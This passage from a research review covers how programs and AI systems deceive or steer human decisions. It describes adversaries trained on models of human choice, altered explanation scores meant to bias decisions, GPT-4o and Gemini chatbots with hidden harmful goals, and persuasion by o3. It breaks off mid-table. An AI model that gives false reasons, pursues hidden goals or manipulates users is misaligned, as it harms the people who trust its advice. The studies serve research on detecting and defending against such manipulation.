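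Arithmetic suggests why. A random sender gives away half on average, so a deceiver that imitates one perfectly keeps 0.5 a round. That is no gain for a sender with a threshold of 0.5, but a gain of 0.4 for a sender with a threshold of 0.1. The checks can force a deceiver to imitate more faithfully, but they can't deter one that gains even from a faithful imitation.

Another drawback is that, under strict settings, the receiver mistook genuinely random senders for impostors and refused their offers, although those senders had no intent behind the offers and could not respond. No setting was best against all three opponents. The threat is believable only because the program carries it out automatically. A receiver that could reconsider would have reason to accept even a poor offer, since it is better than nothing, and the threat would be weaker against a deceiver that expected this.

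### Reputation and learning

When a game is repeated, the target can learn from the deceiver's record, but the deceiver can also build a good record before lying. Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, had people play a game in which one period mattered more than the others. About a quarter of the time, senders who benefited from misleading receivers told the truth until the key period and then lied. This strategy earned more on average than the others they used, because most receivers who had not yet caught the sender lying were not cautious in the key period.

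A truthful record would not have reassured a fully rational receiver, because it is no evidence of honesty if dishonest senders also tell the truth early on. Receivers with coarse knowledge do treat it as evidence. Suppose half of all senders are honest and the other half tell the truth four times and lie the fifth time. After four true messages, a receiver who knows only that dishonest senders tell the truth 80 percent of the time will put the chance that the sender is honest at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁴), or 71 percent. The receiver will then put the chance that the fifth message is true at 94 percent, but the real chance is 50 percent.

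Ettinger and Jehiel could account for their results by assuming that three quarters of the participants reason coarsely. If the same proportion of searchers trusted tracks, the robot in the three-corridor building would escape 87.5 percent of the time by always lying. But people who trust a sender after a run of true messages may not trust a stranger's tracks, so the two proportions aren't directly comparable.

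If searchers learn from their results, the robot's advantage shrinks. While the robot always lies, trusting searchers never find it and informed ones find it half the time, so trusting searchers have a reason to change. Once the share of trusting searchers falls to a third, the robot no longer gains by lying. If the tracks are uninformative, trusting searchers have no reason to change, because following the tracks doesn't lower their chance of finding the robot.

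Deception can continue in such a population if being wary takes effort. Suppose the effort offsets a gain of 10 percentage points in a searcher's chance of success. The two sides are in balance when a third of searchers are trusting and 27 percent of the robot's trails are true. Trusting searchers then find the robot 27 percent of the time and wary ones 37 percent, but the effort of being wary cancels that advantage. False trails still mislead the searchers who trust them, but the robot escapes two thirds of the time, the same as if it left no trails.

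## Can the model be learned from people's past choices?

Wagner and Arkin could specify what their simulated seeker sensed and how it chose because they had designed it. Nobody can do that for a person, but researchers can record many people making the same kind of decision, fit a model to the records, and train a program against the model until it finds signals that work. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs this way and tested them on people in three experiments. Other researchers have since applied learned models to advice from AI systems.

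### Training on a substitute for the target

Dezfouli and colleagues began by fitting a recurrent neural network, a type of network that carries a running summary of past events from one step to the next. After each choice, the network receives that choice, the reward it earned and whatever the person now sees on the screen. It updates its summary, which consists of three to ten numbers depending on the task, and outputs a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network to minimise

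L = −Σ log P(the person's actual choice | everything before it)

summed over all people and trials. A choice to which the network gave a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to L, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had already used such a network to imitate the choices of 101 people, about two thirds of whom had unipolar or bipolar depression.

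The network predicts the next choice directly from the history of signals, without first predicting beliefs as Wagner and Arkin's robot does. None of the numbers in its summary has to represent a particular belief or payoff. The network supplies P(a | s), the probability that a signal search needs, but doesn't explain why the person would choose that way.

Dezfouli and colleagues then froze the network and trained another program, the adversary, to control it. The adversary learns by reinforcement, trying out signals and shifting towards those that score well. In the simplest of the three tasks, its signals are the rewards it offers the simulated person, and it scores a point whenever that person picks the option it favours. An early reward can affect dozens of later choices, so the adversary learns to maximise its total score for the session.

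The adversary could in principle practise on people, but it would need far too many of them. For the simplest task, Dezfouli and colleagues compared 18 settings of the adversary at nine points in training, with 2,000 simulated sessions each time, or 324,000 sessions just to pick the best version. When the adversary meets a real person, the network no longer makes the choices. It only updates its summary after each of the person's choices so that the adversary can pick the next signal.

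### Equal rewards, unequal choices

The simplest task comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A person chooses 100 times between a left and a right square, and sees a smiling face if the choice earns one cent or a sad face if it earns nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will pay if picked, and the person learns the result only for the square they pick. Each square must be set to pay on exactly 25 of the 100 trials. If the number of rewards still due on a square reaches the number of trials left, the task sets that square to pay on every remaining trial, so the adversary can't avoid the rule by holding rewards back.

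Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. They then ran the adversary against 157 new people, who chose the favoured square on 70 percent of trials. With equal rewards on both sides, one might expect 50 percent.

People see only the results of their own choices, and the adversary exploits this. If it puts a reward on the other square when the person is about to pick the favoured one, the reward counts towards the 25 without the person ever seeing it. Suppose someone picks the favoured square 70 times in 100, and the adversary can identify 25 trials on which the chance of that pick is 90 percent. If it places both squares' rewards on those trials, the person will on average collect 22.5 rewards from the favoured square and 2.5 from the other. The person then sees the favoured square pay on 32 percent of picks (22.5 of 70) and the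 other on 8 percent (2.5 of 30), although both squares paid on 25 percent of trials.

In simulated sessions, the trained adversary typically opens with a run of rewards on the favoured square. Once the player has settled there, it gives just enough rewards to keep the player in place, saving the rest for later, and uses up the other square's rewards when the player won't see them. If the player strays, it rewards the favoured square more generously for a while. One simulated player tended to try the other square, find nothing and go straight back, so the adversary learned to put a reward on the other square on the next trial, just after the player had left. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, later analysed the effect of such adversaries geometrically and proposed an audit to detect them.

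### The wrong learner

These tactics depend on predicting one kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of each option's value and usually picks the option with the higher one. After each choice, it updates the estimate for the chosen option only:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose both estimates start at 0 and α is 0.2. One reward on the favoured square raises its estimate to 0.2. Each later unrewarded choice of that square lowers its estimate by a fifth, so the estimate stays above 0. The other square's estimate remains at 0 until a choice of that square is rewarded. A few rewards are therefore enough to keep a Q-learner on the favoured square for a long time. The adversary found this weakness. In the first half of the session, it gave a few rewards on the favoured square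 and none on the other, and it left most of the other square's rewards until late. It steered Q-learners to the favoured square 73.4 percent of the time.

People don't learn the way a Q-learner does. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, which used programs to search for better models, reports that people's choices in a similar task depended heavily on the latest reward. A reward two to ten trials back made people slightly more likely to switch, whereas it would make a Q-learner more likely to stay.

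A deceiver that prepares for the wrong learner loses most of its advantage. Dan and Loewenstein had found the same in simulations that compared Q-learning with CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration), a model of human choice. All the figures in the table come from simulations, and the last four are for networks that imitate people or Q-learners.

| Designed to steer | Tested on | Steering rate | Source |
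|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners, rewards fixed in advance | Q-learners | 64% | Dan and Loewenstein |
| CATIE, rewards fixed in advance | Q-learners | 53% | Dan and Loewenstein |
| Q-learners, rewards react to choices | Q-learners | 70% | Dan and Loewenstein |
| CATIE, rewards react to choices | Q-learners | 52% | Dan and Loewenstein |
| Q-learners | Network imitating Q-learners | 73.8% | Dezfouli and colleagues |
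| People | Network imitating Q-learners | 55.2% | Dezfouli and colleagues |
| People | Network imitating people | 76.4% | Dezfouli and colleagues |
| Q-learners | Network imitating people | 58.1% | Dezfouli and colleagues |

A reward schedule designed around the wrong model of the target can work less well than one designed without a model. Dan and Loewenstein also tried a common-sense schedule that put all the favoured option's rewards at the start and all the other option's rewards at the end. It steered Q-learners 55 percent of the time, slightly more often than either schedule designed for CATIE.

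### Outside the training data

Even a network trained on the right learner can fail, because the adversary creates situations that were rare or absent in the records. Dezfouli and colleagues took their records from the competition's published data. According to the competition's page *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)*, 400 of the 500 people in that dataset faced rewards placed at random, with each option rewarded on a quarter of trials. At those odds, the chance that five choices in a row all earn a reward is about one in a thousand, so 400 people making 100 choices each would produce only about 40 such runs. An adversary that opens with a run of rewards soon reaches histories that had few examples in the training data, but the network still outputs a probability for every choice.

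Machine-learning researchers call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. They are especially dangerous here because the adversary searches for whatever scores best on the network. If the network wrongly predicts that an odd sequence of rewards would make people pick the favoured square every time, training will push the adversary towards that sequence.

Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to reduce the problem. They also suggest repeatedly testing the adversary on people, retraining the network on the results and training a new adversary. They expect this to converge in many cases but did not try it.

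The adversary steered the network 76.4 percent of the time and real people 70 percent. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those in the records, but the same gap would appear if the network predicted poorly for histories unlike those in the records. Unusual histories don't always spoil the predictions, since the adversary for Q-learners did almost as well against the real algorithm (73.4 percent) as against the network (73.8 percent). But Q-learning follows one short rule, which a network can recover from ordinary examples, while people's reactions to unusual histories may not follow from their reactions to ordinary ones. More varied records would help. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* uses more than 600,000 choices by 862 people whose rewards followed different patterns, and reports that the size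 and variety of this dataset let neural networks capture behaviour that basic learning models miss.

### Provoking mistakes and winning trust

In their second experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to make people commit errors. Participants saw 350 symbols, one after another, and had to press the space bar for a common symbol but not for a rare one. There were always 35 rare symbols, and the adversary could only decide when they appeared. It received no information about the participant, so it couldn't adapt to anyone's mistakes. It relied on a network trained on data from 770 people who had seen the rare symbols at random points.

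The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare symbols were placed randomly. That is 23 percent more, but only about two extra errors in 350 trials. The adversary put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people in the records were more likely to press the bar by mistake. It did not put them all there, presumably because people can stay alert for a short stretch in which the rare symbol keeps appearing. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone with 32 or more errors in either condition. If the adversary caused some people to reach that limit, the comparison understates its effect.

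The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person receives 20 units of money and can invest any part of it with a trustee. The investment triples, and the trustee, played by the adversary, returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of it. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to the choices of 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random. They then used the network to train two versions of the adversary, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' final totals as equal as possible.

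The selfish adversary played against 209 people and earned significantly more than the random trustee. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75 percent to encourage them. This resembles the strategy that Ettinger and Jehiel saw in people, who told the truth until the period that mattered most. The program learned its strategy from a score and a model of investors, without anyone suggesting it.

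The fair adversary, which faced 155 people, also had to win trust. If a person invests x units and the trustee returns a share r of the tripled sum, the two earn the same in that round when

20 − x + 3xr = 3x(1 − r)

If the person invests 10, the trustee gives each player 20 by returning one third of what it receives (r = 1/3). If the person invests less than 5, no repayment can equalize their payoffs, because the person keeps more than 15 and the trustee has less than 15 even if it returns nothing. The fair adversary therefore also repaid small early investments generously, but its later repayments stayed in proportion to what people invested. The final gap between the players was smaller than with either the selfish or the random trustee.

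### Models against intuition

In all three experiments, Dezfouli and colleagues compared their adversaries with random or equal treatment, so it remains unclear whether a clever person could have designed something as good by hand. Dan and Loewenstein had devised the two-square task for the Choice Engineering Competition, which was meant to settle that question. They invited "choice engineers" to steer people using quantitative models and "choice architects" to do so using psychological principles, both under the rule of 25 rewards a side. The results appeared in 2025 in two papers that seem to contradict each other.

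The organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that choice engineering was the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule used CATIE and significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that the best entry, their algorithm RaCaS ("regularity as carrot and stick"), came from intuition. It steered people to the favoured option 69.8 percent of the time. The idea came from watching colleagues try earlier designs. According to *Behind RaCaS*, these colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic.

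RaCaS rewards choices in a pattern that people can work out. At first, every second choice of the favoured option earns a reward. The interval then grows in stages to every fifth choice and shortens again towards the end. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops until they return to the favoured one and stay with it. After ten choices in a row without a reward, the pattern becomes easier. The other option carries a reward only on trials when the favoured one is also due to give one, or at the end of the session. Someone who has spotted the pattern is unlikely to switch just when they expect a reward, so they miss most of the other option's rewards.

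The two papers disagree mostly because the competition had two tracks. In the static track, entrants fixed all the rewards in advance, so everyone assigned to a given schedule got the same sequence. In the dynamic track, entrants submitted a program that could respond to each person's choices. RaCaS was a dynamic entry, and Dan and Loewenstein had planned to judge the tracks separately. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the organisers' 2023 preprint as an account of the static track. The two verdicts are compatible if the ranking that puts CATIE first also covers the static track.

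| Design | Based on | Reacts to choices | Steering rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best static entry | CATIE, if the ranking covers this track | No | About 65% |
| Static entry by the RaCaS team | Intuition | No | About 64% |
| RaCaS | Intuition | Yes | 69.8% |
| Adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues (not an entry) | Learned network | Yes | 70% |

The 65 percent figure is inferred from the two versions of RaCaS beating the best static entry by roughly 4.5 and 5.5 percentage points.

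RaCaS's lead is about what one would expect from reacting to people's choices. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, letting the schedule react raised the steering rate from 64 to 70 percent with the same model of the learner, and the RaCaS team gained about as much by moving from a static design to a dynamic one. RaCaS's lead is therefore weak evidence that intuition beats models. A fairer comparison would be with a dynamic program built on a good model of people. The closest example is the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, which did the same task under the same rule. Its score is practically identical to RaCaS's, though the scores come from separate groups of people and RaCaS's margin of error is about two points.

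The static results don't show a large advantage for models either. *Behind RaCaS* reports that its team's static entry was not significantly different from the winner. Hebrew University claims that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed schedules based on intuition. Both claims could be true if the organisers compared the CATIE schedule with all the intuition-based schedules together, or with weaker ones.

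In this task, a learned model steers people about as well as a good strategy designed by hand, but it doesn't require anyone to think of the strategy. Dezfouli and colleagues could adapt their method from a task with rewards to one with rare symbols and then one with repayments by collecting new records of people's choices and changing how the adversary was scored. A strategy for placing rewards on one square wouldn't help in a trust game.

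### Is it deception if every reward is real?

The timing of the rewards in the two-square task gave people misleading evidence about which square was better, although both squares paid equally often. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the result as a "false estimate of reality". Nobody received a false message, as every smiling face was worth a cent.

People who faced RaCaS collected about 25 rewards each on average, roughly 19 from the favoured option and 6 or 7 from the other. Given how often they chose each option, the favoured one gave them a reward about 27 percent of the time and the other about 21 percent, when the true figure for both was 25 percent. The gap is much smaller than in the earlier example of perfect hiding (32 against 8 percent), partly because RaCaS had to release its leftover rewards near the end, where some people found them. The gap was wider for much of the session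 because the other option gave no rewards at first.

The mistake also cost people a little money. People who chose the favoured option 40 to 60 percent of the time earned 28 cents on average, and the rest earned 24.6 cents. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of person who keeps exploring, so it isn't a precise measure of what the steering cost.

Hiding real rewards resembles paltering, except that the person's own choices determine which truths they see, and the deceiver puts the inconvenient ones where the person won't look. RaCaS fits Ettinger and Jehiel's definition of deception well, because its designers withheld the other option's rewards partly to make the favoured one seem more rewarding, and they exploited that impression. It plausibly fits Sobel's definition too, if we treat the sequence of rewards as a message, because people's beliefs would have been closer to the truth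 if the rewards had been placed without regard to their choices.

It is harder to say whether the learned adversary deceives. Its score counted only people's choices, so it would have scored just as well with a person who knew that the squares were equal and picked the favoured one out of habit. Sarkadi and colleagues require an intention to cause a false belief, and the adversary's training did not distinguish true beliefs from false ones. The adversary more easily meets a definition based on function, because hiding rewards works largely by giving people a mistaken impression, and training kept the tactic because it worked.

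We can't tell from the steering rate whether people had that impression. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think people were drawn to the pattern itself, but can't tell whether they liked being able to predict rewards, feeling in control or something else. Someone who chooses the favoured option because it is predictable, while believing that both pay the same, has been influenced but not deceived. The researchers propose asking participants how much control they felt and how confident they were about when rewards would come. Asking which option people thought paid more, and by how much, would be more revealing.

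Of the agents in the other tasks, the selfish trustee is the most plausible deceiver. Its early repayments were real money, but they gave people reason to expect cooperation that it later withdrew, and it profited from the larger investments that followed. The fair trustee encouraged investment in a similar way but did not exploit it. Rearranging the symbols may not have deceived anyone, since people can press a key by mistake without believing anything false.

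People in the two-square task were face-value targets because they had no reason to suspect that the rewards depended on what they were likely to do next. By tossing a coin before every choice, they could have protected themselves without understanding the adversary. They would have picked the favoured square half the time, whatever the adversary did, and earned 25 cents on average, about as much as the people who tried to work out RaCaS.

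## Can distorted advice steer human decisions?

The adversary in the two-square task chose people's rewards, whereas an adviser controls only what it tells them. A model of the listener can still help the adviser choose what to say. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested this with the explanations that some AI systems show beside their recommendations.

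Such an explanation is a list of scores, one for each feature of the case. If the system is predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, a positive score means the feature counted towards yes, and a negative score means it counted towards no. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate these scores from the system's behaviour. Li and Yin instead picked a decision in advance and calculated scores that would lead the reader to it.

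### Fitting the model and altering the scores

Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people used explanations. Each person made 15 decisions in one of four tasks: judging whether someone earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, whether a passage of text is biased, or whether it is toxic. For each case, they saw an AI recommendation explained with scores from LIME or SHAP. In some of these explanations, Li and Yin had randomly removed or exaggerated some scores. These changes made the records more varied, which should reduce extrapolation error.

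For each task, they then fitted a two-layer neural network that predicts the person's decision from the features of the case, the recommendation, the scores, and each feature multiplied by its score. They included the last input because a large score might draw attention to a feature. On data held back from training, the networks correctly predicted 74 percent of decisions in the income task, 79 percent for reoffending, 65 percent for media bias and 76 percent for toxicity, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

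The search for false scores is a gradient search, like the one Dragan and colleagues used for a robot arm. It starts with random scores between −1 and 1 and tries to reduce

−log P(intended decision | features, recommendation, scores)

The search stops after 100 steps, or earlier if this number falls below 0.1, meaning the network gives the intended decision a probability of at least 90 percent. Li and Yin ran the search five times for each case and averaged the results.

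They also wanted the altered scores to agree with the recommendation, so the scores had to add up to a positive number for a yes and a negative number for a no. That leaves the deceiver a lot of freedom. In this invented example, the system recommends "above $50,000" and the deceiver wants the reader to disagree:

| Feature | System's score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.30 | 0.50 |
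| Working hours | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Age | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Occupation | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Both columns support the recommendation, but the altered one does so only narrowly, and it gives the reader a strong reason for doubt.

In practice, the altered scores did not always agree with the recommendation. The search enforces the rule with a penalty of either 0 or 1, which small changes in the scores usually leave unchanged, so the penalty's gradient is usually zero and can't guide the search. The correlation between the sum of the scores and the recommendation ranged from 0.38 to 0.73 across tasks, compared with 0.88 to 0.97 for SHAP. LIME did little better than the altered scores, at 0.40 to 0.78, so a mismatch would not have revealed the tampering.

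The recommendation and the facts of the case stay the same. Only the stated reasons are false, because the scores no longer describe how the system reached its recommendation. It is as if a nurse passed on a doctor's diagnosis accurately but made up the grounds for it. LIME and SHAP only approximate the system and can disagree about the same case, but they are meant to describe it. Li and Yin's search needed only the system's recommendations, not access to the system itself. The false reasons matter because people use them to judge whether to follow the advice.

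### Unfair decisions

In their first test, Li and Yin played an adversary who wants people to treat two groups differently. In the income task, the adversary wanted people to judge that every man earned above $50,000 and every woman earned below it, regardless of their actual income. The other tasks followed the same pattern. Across the tasks, 310 people saw altered explanations and 603 saw explanations from SHAP or LIME. All of them saw the AI's real recommendations.

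Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing the rates of false positives (wrongly saying yes) and false negatives (wrongly saying no) between groups. If people wrongly said yes for 30 percent of low-earning men and 10 percent of low-earning women, the false-positive gap would be 20 percentage points.

| Task | Group pushed towards yes | Participants (altered, SHAP, LIME) | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
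|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Men | 82, 86, 65 | Significantly worse | No significant change |
| Reoffending | Black defendants | 92, 89, 71 | Significantly worse | No significant change |
| Media bias | Democratic-leaning texts | 71, 60, 59 | No significant change | Significantly worse |
| Toxicity | Texts aimed at white people | 65, 88, 85 | Marginally worse | No significant change |

Three of the eight measures worsened significantly. If the altered explanations had no effect and the measures were independent, three or more would worsen significantly by chance in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The explanations therefore probably did steer people's decisions, but less consistently than intended. Pushing one group towards yes and the other towards no, regardless of the truth, should have widened both gaps in every task.

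The network for media bias was the least accurate of the four, yet that task produced the result with the strongest statistical support. With only four tasks, this may be a coincidence, but it fits the earlier point that a deceiver's model only has to be good enough to pick a signal that works.

Participants also rated the explanations for usefulness, transparency and four other qualities. The altered explanations got much the same ratings as the genuine ones, with one exception. In the toxicity task, people who saw altered explanations trusted the AI less than people who saw LIME explanations. With six ratings, four tasks and two genuine methods, there were 48 comparisons, so one exception could well be chance. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything wrong. The evidence is indirect, because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and none of the rating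 questions asked whether it seemed false.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested a cruder deception, in which the recommendation was wrong as well. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, with the AI's answer and an explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. People said they relied on the explanation about 65 percent of the time, and in those cases their average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they said they relied on their own knowledge, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The first pair of figures overstates how gullible people were, because anyone who recognised a wrong answer would probably have cited their own knowledge instead. Fan and colleagues also measured people's trust rather than their decisions.

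### Better decisions from the same method

Li and Yin then used the same networks to help people. They now set the intended decision to a best guess at the right answer, combining the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what an unaided person would decide. Among 276 new participants, the altered explanations raised accuracy significantly more than SHAP and LIME did in the income, reoffending and media-bias tasks. They made no significant difference in the toxicity task, perhaps because participants were already right more than 80 percent of the time.

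Much of the improvement probably came from getting people to follow the AI more often. The best guesses were at most 3 percentage points more accurate than the AI's own recommendations, but the AI was 4 to 25 points more accurate than simulated unaided people. The reasons were as false as before, and better accuracy doesn't settle whether it is ethical to give people false reasons.

Li and Yin compared their explanations only with genuine ones, so they did not show that a model of real readers was necessary. Scores altered by hand might have worked too. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 21,263 judgements about whether a person or an AI had written a short text, and fitted a model to them. They then trained a language model to write hints about what to look for, with a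 reward based on how likely the fitted model predicted a reader was to answer correctly.

In an experiment with 1,277 new people, readers who saw these hints were right 63.8 percent of the time, compared with 50.2 percent for readers who saw no hints. Shu and colleagues also trained a version on judgements by a language model imitating a person. Readers who saw that version's hints were right only 55.2 percent of the time. The language model was a poor substitute for real people because it was much better at the task, getting 76.4 percent correct compared with their 51.3 percent. As with the adversary trained on Q-learners, modelling the wrong target removed most of the advantage.

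These hints were meant to help, but the same method could be used for paltering. One AI-written text contained the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint could truthfully describe this as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, or as informal, emotional language, which suggests a person. If hints were rewarded for leading readers to the answer a deceiver prefers, training would favour whichever true description did so. Shu and colleagues did not try training hints this way.

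### Advisers with a hidden goal

A chatbot can also distort its advice without a model fitted to anyone's behaviour. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 233 people took advice from one of three versions of GPT-4o. Each person worked through three imaginary situations, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as dealing with criticism at work). Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options before and after talking to the chatbot for at least ten turns.

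The neutral version had instructions to help. The second had a hidden goal. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points if the person came to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

| Change in preference | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
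|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 percent for the first two figures, but its main text and detailed results both give the values shown here. Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, is between 0.64 and 0.68 for the harmful changes. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The comparison is with a helpful adviser, so the effect combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice. The harmful changes include switches from one harmful option to another.

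In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, giving a chatbot with a hidden goal a list of tactics made almost no difference. They conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm. But the chatbot without the tactics also received the participant's personality scores and instructions to reason about the person's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions before replying. In effect, it had to improvise a model of its target, so the experiment doesn't show that a goal works on its own. The tactics may also have made people more suspicious of the chatbot. In the financial situations, 28.9 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when it had the tactics, compared with 13.2 percent when it didn't, though this difference was not significant.

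A much larger study gives mixed support to the finding about tactics. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. They told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other not to deceive people or invent facts. In the policy conversations, tactics appeared in 30.3 percent of the first version's replies and 8.8 percent of the second's, yet the two were about equally effective, and both changed more opinions than one-sided information cards did. In the health conversations, only the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did.

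The version told not to deceive may have worked mainly by arguing one side, so its success isn't clear evidence of deception. Talking to an AI also doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), advisers with no hidden goal, whether AI or human, didn't change how people split real money between themselves and a charity.

### A fitted model or only a goal?

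Steering people in conversation does not seem to require accurate predictions of how their beliefs will change. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in most conditions had a hidden incentive, harmful or benign. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then read the finished conversations and predicted the second rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. The best model was off by 14.3 points on average, compared with about 16 for predicting no change for everyone. Adding people's demographic details and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

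A deceiver has a harder task than these models did, because it must predict the effect of its words before it speaks. But a chatbot can see how the person replies and try something else, whereas Li and Yin's altered scores had to work the first time.

| Study | Model fitted to people's decisions? | What guided the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Yin | Yes, about 4,000 decisions | Predicted chance of the intended decision |
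| Shu and colleagues | Yes, 21,263 decisions | Predicted chance of a correct decision |
| Fan and colleagues | No | A set of persuasive styles |
| Sabour and colleagues | No | Hidden goal, personality scores and instructions to reason about the person |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No | Hidden goal, with or without tactics |
| Shen and colleagues | No | Hidden incentive, with or without a personal profile |

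None of these experiments compared a fitted model with a plain hidden goal on the same task, so they can't show how much a fitted model would add to a capable chatbot. Their percentages aren't comparable, because one measures changed preferences in imaginary purchases and another measures a wider gap in error rates.

Advice with a hidden goal sways people much less when they learn about the goal. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some of them used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards its goal. The warnings in effect turned targets who took advice at face value into wary ones. Because everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, the results don't show how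 often such warnings would turn people against honest advice.

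## Do language models plan around what their listener believes?

A chatbot with a hidden goal can sway people, but that doesn't show that it works out what each person believes, because one good speech can win over a crowd of strangers. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game called MindGames to separate the two abilities. In this game, a persuader who reveals too much loses.

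The persuader wants a listener to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things that the listener may care about, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the listener knows five. In one game about AI policy, the listener likes safety, fast development and public trust, so we count each increase as 1 and each decrease as −1. The four facts the listener is missing, shown below, come from Moore and colleagues' example, and we invented the starting values to fit them.

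| Proposal | Value from what the listener knows | Facts the listener lacks | Value after two chosen facts | Value with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (persuader's choice) | 0 | Faster development | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | Faster development, more public trust | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | Less safety | 0 | 0 |

The listener starts out preferring C. To win, the persuader has to reveal that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, but keep quiet about B. Revealing only one of these facts produces a tie, and revealing everything makes B the best choice. This is paltering, and by Sobel's definition it is also deception, because the persuader could have revealed everything. The listener gains by moving from C to A, but less than it would have gained from B.

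In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the listener knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, it has to find out by asking.

### A listener that only facts can move

In the first experiment, the listener was a program. It answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing, believed every fact it heard and chose the proposal with the highest value. Eloquence had no effect on it. Moore and colleagues had OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, play about 200 games in each condition. They compared it with 124 people from an earlier study, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*

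| Persuader | Success, revealed | Success, hidden |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 65% | 6% |
| People | 22% | 29% |

In the hidden condition, o3 disclosed an average of 5.3 facts per game. Moore and colleagues' estimate of chance performance assumes that two of the nine facts are needed to win and two others spoil the result. Under that assumption, a persuader that revealed five random facts would win about 8 percent of games, so o3 did no better than chance. People disclosed only 2.5 facts per game. Revealing two or three random facts would win between 3 and 6 percent of games, but people won 29 percent, so they must have been choosing facts with the listener in mind.

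The model o3 asked 4.7 questions per game, compared with people's 6.1, but didn't use the answers to choose better facts. When it could see the listener's beliefs and values, it chose the right facts three times as often as people did. Moore and colleagues infer that o3 can calculate which facts will change a listener's mind once it has this information, but has trouble getting it. They acknowledge other possible explanations, including weak planning over several steps and a listener less cooperative than the people in the model's training data. The earlier model o1-preview had shown the same pattern, succeeding in 78 percent of games when the listener's beliefs and values were revealed but not significantly more often than chance when they were hidden.

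### Why people are easier to persuade

Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with human listeners. In the second experiment, they assigned values to the listeners, who could earn a bonus for choosing well according to those values. In the third, the listeners used their own values, which the researchers had measured beforehand with a survey.

| Listener | Condition | o3 (games) | People (games) |
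|---|---|---|---|
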